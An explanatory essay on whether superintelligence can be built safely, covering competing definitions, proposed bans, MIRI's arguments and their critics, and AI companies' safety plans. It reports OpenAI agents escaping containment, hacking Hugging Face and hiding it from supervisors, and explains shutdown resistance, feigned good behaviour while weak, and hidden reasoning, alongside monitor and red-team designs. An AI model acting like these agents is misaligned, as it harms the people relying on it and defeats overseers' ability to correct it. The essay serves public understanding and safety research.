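# Whether artificial superintelligence can be built safely, and whether present-day AI should be governed first

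## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to planning and persuasion. None exists as of December 2026. Many AI companies are openly trying to build it, and bills in the United States and the United Kingdom seek to ban it, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

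The debate is about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, and whether governments should deal with the AI already in use first. These questions are hard to settle partly because the evidence is incomplete, and partly because people mean quite different things by "superintelligence", "safely" and "first", and can argue for a long time without noticing the difference.

### Kinds of AI

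Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as scoring loan applications or recognising faces. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known example. A narrow system can beat every person at its task. Chess programs have done so for decades, but nobody counts them as superintelligent because they can only play chess.

A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. A model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Developers do not write the behaviour line by line. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature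 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. A model's scale is usually measured by the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer, used to train it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI at human level across all cognitive domains. Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition and on who chooses the tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described it as theoretical. The only candidates are the frontier models, which look much more like AGI when the tasks are exam questions and programming jobs than when they are whole occupations.

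AGI matters here mostly as a step towards superintelligence. AI that could match people at AI research could develop more capable AI, which could do that research better still, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think this loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, so the treaty they propose would halt progress before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research.

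Popular explanations often rank these terms, with narrow AI at the bottom as the AI of today. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, for example, describes narrow AI as "today's single-task systems". That was a fair description of AI ten years ago, but the leading systems are now general-purpose models that write software and prove theorems. A law regulating "existing narrow AI", read literally, would cover a bank's loan-scoring program but not Claude, GPT or Gemini. "Present-day AI" is the better term for everything now in use, because it includes both narrow systems and general-purpose models.

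### Whose superintelligence?

Advocates of prohibiting superintelligence define it in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work, defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, organised a public statement calling for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the institute's definition as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Their press release, quoted by Common Dreams, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that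 could destroy or disempower humanity. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it more broadly.

| Definition | Compared with | Over how many tasks | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | "humans" | all cognitive tasks | substantial |
| Future of Life Institute | all humans | most cognitive tasks | any |
| The Act, in its sponsors' summary | "human" performance | a broad range of domains or tasks | a match is enough |
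| The Act, in its sponsors' press release | "human" performance | most domains | any |

No 2026 model meets MIRI's definition, because a model fails it if people can match the model at even one cognitive task. The Future of Life Institute's wording is less strict about the number of tasks, but it requires a model to outperform all humans, so at chemistry a model has to beat the best chemist.

Whether a 2026 model could fall under the Act depends partly on which humans it is compared with, and the press release's phrase "human cognitive performance" leaves that open. A frontier model knows more law, medicine and chemistry than an average adult, speaks more languages and writes better programs, so a prosecutor could credibly argue that it exceeds human performance across most domains. The argument is much weaker if the model is compared with the leading specialist in each domain. The bill's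 structure favours the comparison with specialists, because it pairs the permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on "advanced AI", and the pause would be largely redundant if the ban already covered every frontier model. Casar also said, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The wording in the sponsors' summary is broader. It covers AI that only matches human performance, and even AI that someone could "easily" modify to do so, which includes AGI as well as superintelligence.

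The bill may still ban a model that falls outside its definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to a separate clause against any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In their press release, the sponsors describe today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Given that wording, it is difficult to see how the strongest models of 2026 would stay legal, whatever the sponsors intended.

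The Act's other test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is about danger and not directly about intelligence. According to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the system must be able to "plan and execute" the destruction, which would exclude a narrow program that designs pathogens for someone else to release. Including danger in the definition also partly settles the question of safety before anyone looks at evidence. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. That does not follow from the institute's definition, which mentions only performance, so whether people could control such a system remains to be found out.

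Inspectors cannot directly measure whether an AI is smarter than humans, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting the FLOP used in training, which can be counted, and having inspectors monitor the chips. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

The word has had another, unrelated use since September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Its text, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints, takes its definition from the existing statute on artificial intelligence. According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), that statute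 covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The order's term therefore also covers the loan-scoring program.

This makes American official statements easy to misread. Common Dreams reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, "We will only encourage superintelligence." A listener who knew the technical term would have taken this as a promise to build machines that surpass people at everything. But in the same speech Trump explained that documents should say "super" instead of "artificial", because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A day later the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*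 interprets this, surely correctly, as a remark about AI in general.

The new term is not yet used consistently. The order asked Trump's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence within 60 days, by November 28. On December 6, Giella still gave the borrowed definition and found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of the State and Energy departments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it.

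### What "safely" can mean

In one sense, an AI system is safe if it does what its developers and users intend. Making it do so is called alignment. Alignment is difficult because a model's behaviour comes from training, so developers cannot write a goal into it by hand. They test the trained model and infer from the tests what it will do in situations they have not tried.

Safety can also mean oversight, which is people's ability to see what a system is doing and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Oversight matters most when alignment fails, because someone who notices that a system is badly aligned can switch it off and limit damage that might otherwise be catastrophic.

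In 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke out of containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide it. Breaking into Hugging Face was a failure of alignment. Trying to hide their actions was an attack on oversight, because supervisors cannot correct behavior they don't know about.

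People can also do harm with AI that works perfectly, because an obedient system obeys criminals and dictators as readily as anyone else. Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks, new biological weapons, mass surveillance, wars that AI makes more tempting to start, and economic disorder from rapid automation. To be safe in this sense, a society must survive the use of AI by its own members and its enemies. One approach is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Another is resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm whatever its source.

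Writers differ in which of these meanings they use. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, asks for systems incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive misuse, and rest their case mainly on AI that escapes control. Solving alignment would go a long way towards answering Scher and colleagues, but would do little to reassure someone who fears a police state with an obedient superintelligence.

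None of this specifies how much risk is acceptable, and no developer can promise zero risk. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 million deaths. Scher and colleagues call even that risk unacceptable. They compare it with fields such as nuclear power, where regulators insist on strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill a tiny fraction as many people.

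People may dispute that conclusion for two reasons, which need different replies. Some may think 10% is far too high, and the reply to them depends on evidence about AI systems. Others may accept the figure but think the benefits are worth the risk. Evidence about AI will not do much to change their minds, because the disagreement is about values and about who is entitled to take risks on behalf of everyone else. The conclusion also depends on who has the burden of proof. Ignorance about whether superintelligence is safe is a reason to wait if builders must first show that it is safe, but a reason to continue if critics must first show that it is dangerous.

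### What "first" can mean

A legislator who wants to "deal with today's AI first" may mean that present-day AI should get more attention than superintelligence. Hearings, research grants and newspaper space are limited. How much the two compete for them is an empirical question, and work on one may help with the other.

"First" can also mean earlier in time, with governments regulating present-day AI before they turn to superintelligence. For example, the White House Accord, a voluntary safety framework described in Business Standard, calls for checks on the models companies are developing but doesn't make any later step wait for the results. This order is contentious only if superintelligence might arrive before governments address it.

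The most demanding meaning of "first" is as a condition, under which nobody builds anything more powerful until governments and companies have shown that they can manage present-day AI. One part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act works this way, pausing advanced AI until a federal regulator has rules in place. Anyone who means "first" in this sense is asking for a halt of unknown length. Even if they regard superintelligence as a distant fantasy, they may find themselves allied with people who want a halt because they fear it.

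### Four views

On the prohibition view, nobody should build superintelligence, at least until someone has shown that it is safe. Scher and colleagues think that solving the critical problems of alignment could take decades, and they would lift their prohibition once researchers had done so. Sanders and Casar call for a permanent ban.

The build-with-safeguards view is that developers can build superintelligence safely if they take enough care. Some of its supporters add that developers also need enough time. These supporters favour pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

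The full-speed view is that development should go ahead without new limits on its pace. Kratsios came close to this view when he used the phrase "permissionless innovation" at the Security Council, although MeriTalk also reports that the administration tests new models with the companies that make them.

The present-systems-first view is that governments should prioritise the AI already in use over a still-hypothetical superintelligence. It is easier to combine with the other views than they are with one another. Someone who means only that present-day AI deserves more attention can also favour building superintelligence at full speed, while someone who means that present-day AI must be governed before superintelligence is built will side with the prohibitionists for now.

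## The case that superintelligence cannot yet be built safely

The best-known case for prohibition is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill every human being, though they do not rule out safe superintelligence in principle. MIRI's online essay *The Problem* makes much the same argument more briefly and puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

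The argument rests on four claims. Developers train AI instead of designing it. Training does not reliably produce the goals they intend. Most goals give a capable system a reason to gain power and resist correction. And if a superintelligence acts on that reason, nobody can undo the result. Most critics accept some of these claims and reject others. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, likewise considers separately whether AI would seek power, whether it would get it, and whether catastrophe would follow.

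### Trained rather than designed

An engineer can explain what each part of a bridge is for, but nobody can do this for a frontier model. Training starts from random weights. A computer runs the model on some text, measures how far its prediction of the next word was from the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, over trillions of words, then use a related procedure to reinforce the answers that human raters prefer.

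Few people dispute any of this, but there is disagreement about how much it matters. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote about the book, points out that models learn from a vast amount of human writing and so acquire concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in training. He adds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that researchers who look inside models often find concepts that people recognise, though he admits that these are also the easiest to find. A system also doesn't have to work like a human mind to be reliable. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes no person would make but are still good enough for many uses.

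The reply is that a model can know what honesty is without being honest. MIRI also doubts that better tools for reading models would be enough. The ability to plan around obstacles makes a system both useful and dangerous, so there is no separate harmful part for developers to find and remove. If they penalise suspicious reasoning whenever they see it, they may train the model to hide it.

### Whether training produces the intended goals

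Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but people came to care about sweet food and sex, which used to serve that end, rather than about passing on genes. They then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to be helpful may likewise give it drives that merely coincide with helpfulness during training. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing the right goal to train for.

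Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent. Natural selection can only act on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

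They are right about the difference, but direct control over the weights does not solve the whole problem. In a 2022 experiment described in *IABIED Book Review*, researchers trained an AI to reach a coin in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed the coin. Gradient descent had access to every weight, but "get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward, so nothing in training could separate them. Placing the coin at random during training fixes this, but someone has to think of doing it. With a superintelligence, the situation that matters most is a real opportunity to seize power, and nobody can safely include that in the training.

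Yudkowsky has also long argued that human values are a tiny fraction of possible goals, so an imprecise method will almost certainly miss them. Critics reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn anything. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and nearly all of them predict the next point badly, yet trained networks predict well because training favours simple patterns over arbitrary ones. This seems a good answer to the counting argument, but it is less reassuring about goals, because the simple pattern may be the wrong one, as it was in CoinRun.

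The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Barnett and colleagues object that the theory makes no testable predictions about the models people already use, which have become much more compliant with each version. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers repeatedly trained those models to sound friendly, so their friendly talk is little evidence of what drives them. Barnett and colleagues respond that, by the same logic, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody trained the coworker to seem generous. Carlsmith makes the point better by arguing that anyone who treats a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

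He also observes that models caught misbehaving have mostly pursued recognisable goals, such as completing the task. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, were looking for the answers to their assignment. The hack was alarming, but it is not much evidence of alien goals.

### Why most goals favour power

The chess program Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces because captures help it win, not out of hostility. MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to treat people similarly.

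Take any goal G, and a system that chooses whatever makes G most likely. It compares the probability of G if it keeps running with the probability of G if someone switches it off:

P(G | running) > P(G | switched off)

This inequality holds for almost any G, so the system has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The same comparison gives it a reason to stop people from replacing G with another goal, and to acquire money, computers and influence. None of this requires a survival instinct. MIRI expects useful AI to fit the description closely, because long projects repeatedly run into obstacles and only a system that persistently works around them will finish.

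Carlsmith's objection is probably the best one. The inequality shows that the system has some reason to resist shutdown, but not that it will. Most accountants have some reason to embezzle and do not. He lists four things that affect what the system would do: how much it would gain from power, how content it is with what it can get legitimately, how averse it is to the forbidden act itself, and how much it would lose if it failed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. That would make a takeover worthwhile only if the AI had almost no reason not to attempt it.

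So Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and rejects certain kinds of action regardless of the consequences. Such a system checks whether what it is about to say is a lie, rather than calculating which statement would lead to the fewest lies overall. It would refuse to lie today even if refusing meant telling five lies later. It could behave safely even if its motives were quite alien.

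But people also want AI that is very good at reaching distant goals, and every prohibition gets in the way of that. A system that cannot take one route will look for the nearest one the rules do not cover, which may be almost as harmful. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem and writes that relying on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous". He is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people solve alignment before anyone builds something stronger. Although he criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares, his view of superintelligence itself is closer to theirs than that criticism might suggest.

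### No second try

Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe by watching them fail and fixing the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work for superintelligence. They argue that people can correct an AI while it is too weak to defeat humanity, but once it is strong enough, it would succeed if it tried. Developers would then have to rely on methods they could test only on weaker AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has left.

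To explain why an AI would succeed, MIRI compares it to a small country of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but expects the scientists to find ways to get by with fewer experiments.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI that cannot overpower humanity and AI that can. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but far too weak to conquer the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle ground, where developers can observe problems and correct them. In the book's appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that how slowly a captive dragon grows hardly matters if it kills its owners as an adult. Barnett and colleagues reasonably reply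 that dragons do not exist, so we cannot learn from them.

A better answer, from MIRI, is that developers can fix only the failures they see, and an AI that recognises it is too weak to win has a reason to behave well until it is stronger. A car with faulty brakes has no such motive to pass its test. Gradual progress would therefore help only if weaker systems reveal their flaws and developers notice in time. According to Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breakout in July, and those agents were far from superintelligent.

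A reader can roughly estimate the probability of the book's conclusion by multiplying the probabilities of the links in its argument. If superintelligence is built, and developers train it rather than design it, three links remain. To reach 90%, a reader must give each of them a probability of about 97%, assuming the links before it hold. A reader who gives each link 80% reaches 51%, and one who gives each 50% reaches 12.5%. The objections above make 97% look much too high, but it is harder to see how they could make the conclusion's probability negligible.

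### Why a small chance may be enough

Scher and colleagues argue separately that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable by the standards of nuclear power. This argument is easier to defend because it does not require anyone to be sure that alignment will fail.

The 10% figure comes partly from individuals' estimates. In 2023, Bengio spoke of a 20% chance of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who like Bengio is among the most cited AI researchers, has said he would tell governments the risk is 10% within twenty years, but has also put it at more than 50%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, once gave a range of 10% to 90%.

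It also comes from surveys. The largest, which Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Scher and colleagues cite its finding that 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5%, lower than the 10% that advocates usually quote. When the question was worded differently, as many as 51% gave at least a 10% chance, which suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert in predicting what it will do to civilisation.

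A more basic complaint is that such probabilities of extinction don't measure anything and nobody can check them. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts them with John Graunt's 1662 finding that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six, which he calculated from London's death records and anybody could check. Nuclear engineers also estimate the odds of accidents that have never happened, but they work from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and no comparable data exist for superintelligence.

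This casts more doubt on the number than on the argument. If the true chance were 1%, the expected toll would still be 80 million deaths, and no regulator would license a reactor on those terms. Someone who rejects the argument on the numbers needs a reason to think the risk is tiny, and not knowing how large it is isn't such a reason. It is more reasonable to object that delay has harms and risks of its own. Governments also license nuclear power stations instead of banning them. Scher and colleagues agree that bans are seldom the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but say licensing would not help here because regulators do not know how to align superintelligence either.

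### The argument from computability

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by pure logic in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They asked whether anyone could write a checking program that takes any program and its input and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people. Their proof that nobody can goes like this:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
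2. Take any harmless program T and an input I. T may eventually stop, or it may run for ever.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs for ever.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
6. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every T and I, which is known as the halting problem. So the checker cannot exist.

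The proof is valid but has little to do with superintelligence, since it equally shows that no program can check every spreadsheet macro for harm. It also rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. Another checker could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell", and developers could agree to run only the programs it labels safe. Programmers already work this way with the halting problem. They can easily prove that a program which counts down from ten will stop, even though no method can decide this for every program.

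Developers could likewise design a particular AI so that some safety property is provable. For example, they might route all its commands through a simple program that blocks anything not on a fixed list, and prove that this program works whatever the AI sends it. But choosing the list is hard, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to people, and even an AI restricted to answering yes or no could do harm by giving the wrong answer to someone who trusts it. These practical difficulties are much better reasons for caution than the theorem.

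### The statement of October 2025

MIRI wants governments to begin by building an "off switch", the legal powers and AI hardware tracking they would need to halt frontier development. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out the halt itself in detail. A much larger group has endorsed a shorter demand from the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the work and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that it "will be done safely and controllably".

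The signatories are unusually varied and include Hinton and Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 names soon after the launch. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told Hardin that the statement is a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

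Whether Russell is right depends on what a broad scientific consensus would require, which the statement does not specify. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count, how many may dissent, and what they must agree on. "Will be done safely" is partly a prediction about how companies will behave, so a proven method of alignment would not be enough if nobody trusted the companies to use it. The scientists would also need evidence. A long record of increasingly capable models behaving well would presumably satisfy Barnett and colleagues, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who think good behaviour in weaker systems is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. They would want a theory that predicts how an AI will act in untested situations, and no such theory exists.

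The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. In it, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who did not choose the status quo may have had no opinion or wanted something milder. The poll also came from a campaigning organization, and many respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence.

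Public consent may depend on much more than safety. In a 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. People with that concern could still oppose superintelligence even if every alignment researcher declared it safe. The statement also does not specify which country's public must agree.

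Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive. Mowshowitz reports that Ball thinks only a global body with more or less unchecked power could enforce such a prohibition, and that such a body might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Tegmark replied that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce.

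Ball's other objection is harder to answer. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain call never to build superintelligence, but he objected to the condition that it be proven safe first. Researchers would have to learn how to control very powerful AI, and he does not see how they could if the prohibition stopped them from working on it. Mowshowitz, who signed, replies that a low enough risk would suffice without proof, and that a sensible prohibition would leave ordinary AI development alone for years. But this assumes that regulators could tell when a project was nearing superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to doubt this.

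### A permanent ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the September bill, would ban superintelligence permanently, with no such conditions. Sanders's Senate office had quoted the institute's statement with both conditions in a different bill, a moratorium on new AI data centres that it drafted in March 2026. The September bill would also temporarily pause other advanced AI. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to a new federal department before development and get its approval before releasing anything.

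Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. The banned "precursor characteristics" include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call. Taken literally, that could outlaw almost any chatbot, because a system that can write convincing fiction can also deceive people.

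Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but withheld its endorsement and asked for something "more measured". The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. MIRI's reasoning implies that an American ban alone would not be enough, since a superintelligence built anywhere would be just as deadly. The bill does direct the government to seek international agreements.

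Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to current methods, so it does not support making the ban permanent. MIRI expects that people could in principle find better methods, perhaps after several generations of research. A permanent ban would still apply after they had succeeded, unless Congress repealed it. Sanders has another reason for wanting a permanent ban. He does not think "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should decide humanity's future. Solving alignment would not answer that objection and might strengthen it, since those few people would then have a superintelligence that obeyed them.

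## The case that superintelligence can be built safely

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling a set of cosmic dice. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei accepts that the risk will never be zero but thinks the right choices could make it "very small".

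MIRI could agree with most of this, but it denies that anyone yet knows which choices would make superintelligence safe. The case for building superintelligence therefore depends not only on Amodei's claim but also on whether the companies have a plan that would work.

### The race to the top

Amodei defends running a company that builds AI despite these fears by arguing that others would build it anyway, and that a careful company can lower the total risk, including the risk from its competitors' models. He calls this a "race to the top". Other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices to compete for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that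 "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

An episode from September 2026 supports him. Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and within a day Sam Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). But hosting a few evaluators costs a large company almost nothing. In February 2026, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause development by itself if it could not make its models safe enough. Its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, says that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That describes a race to the bottom, and it suggests that the race to the top works for cheap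 precautions but may fail for expensive ones, which could well matter most.

Amodei also admits that while being ahead gives a company more influence over its competitors, it speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. Nobody can really check this, because it would mean comparing the world with one in which Anthropic never existed.

### Learning from each model

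OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, so it treated early models with great caution. In 2019 it initially held back GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one, watch what goes wrong and fix it, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company also uses several layers of protection, so that an accident can happen only if all of them fail.

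MIRI replied that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, companies should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. OpenAI treats the same uncertainty as a reason to experiment. Experimenting is clearly better when people can survive the mistakes, so the choice between experimenting and stopping again depends on whether weak models would reveal the dangerous flaws.

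Google DeepMind's researchers partly agree with MIRI on this point. For most risks, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends watching for problems and fixing them, but for harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, it recommends precautions in advance. It cites the Manhattan Project's physicists, who had to show by calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. However, the paper also assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's abilities will not leap ahead without a correspondingly large increase in computing power and research effort. On that assumption, developers need to prepare only for the next several steps up in scale.

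Shah and colleagues' paper is probably the most detailed plan from any leading company. It covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, but leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work. They call it a roadmap rather than a solution. OpenAI also acknowledges that using AI's growing intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven".

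### The technical plan

The companies' plans overlap. Developers first write a document describing how the model should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. Another AI then usually grades the model's actions against such a document, and training reinforces the actions that score well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this works very well on average but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. For example, the agents that hacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers. To fill such gaps in training, Shah and colleagues propose searching for situations in which the model misbehaves and adding them. When an answer is too hard for a person to judge, they might have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers while the person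 decides which is right. Researchers call this amplified or scalable oversight.

Developers also try to find out why a model behaves well. Interpretability researchers look for the concepts and procedures in a network's weights. Shah and colleagues hope this work will expose models that only appear to be aligned, but wrote in 2025 that it could not yet do so. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company rewards good results but tries not to grade the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

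Before each release, developers test whether the model can do anything very dangerous, such as break into well-defended computers or help make a pathogen. If it lacks the ability to do serious harm, its goals hardly matter yet. Once it has that ability, testers attack the safeguards. Some play malicious users, while others train or instruct the model to cause harm and check whether the monitoring stops it. Developers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes tests by outsiders as well as by the company.

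Google then released Argon in stages. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that vetted cybersecurity defenders got it first, with paying customers next and everyone else later. Shah and colleagues would limit the permissions of a model in use and record everything it does, much as a bank would with an employee who might be a thief. A monitor that needs little compute would check all the model's outputs and pass the suspicious ones to a more capable monitor that needs more.

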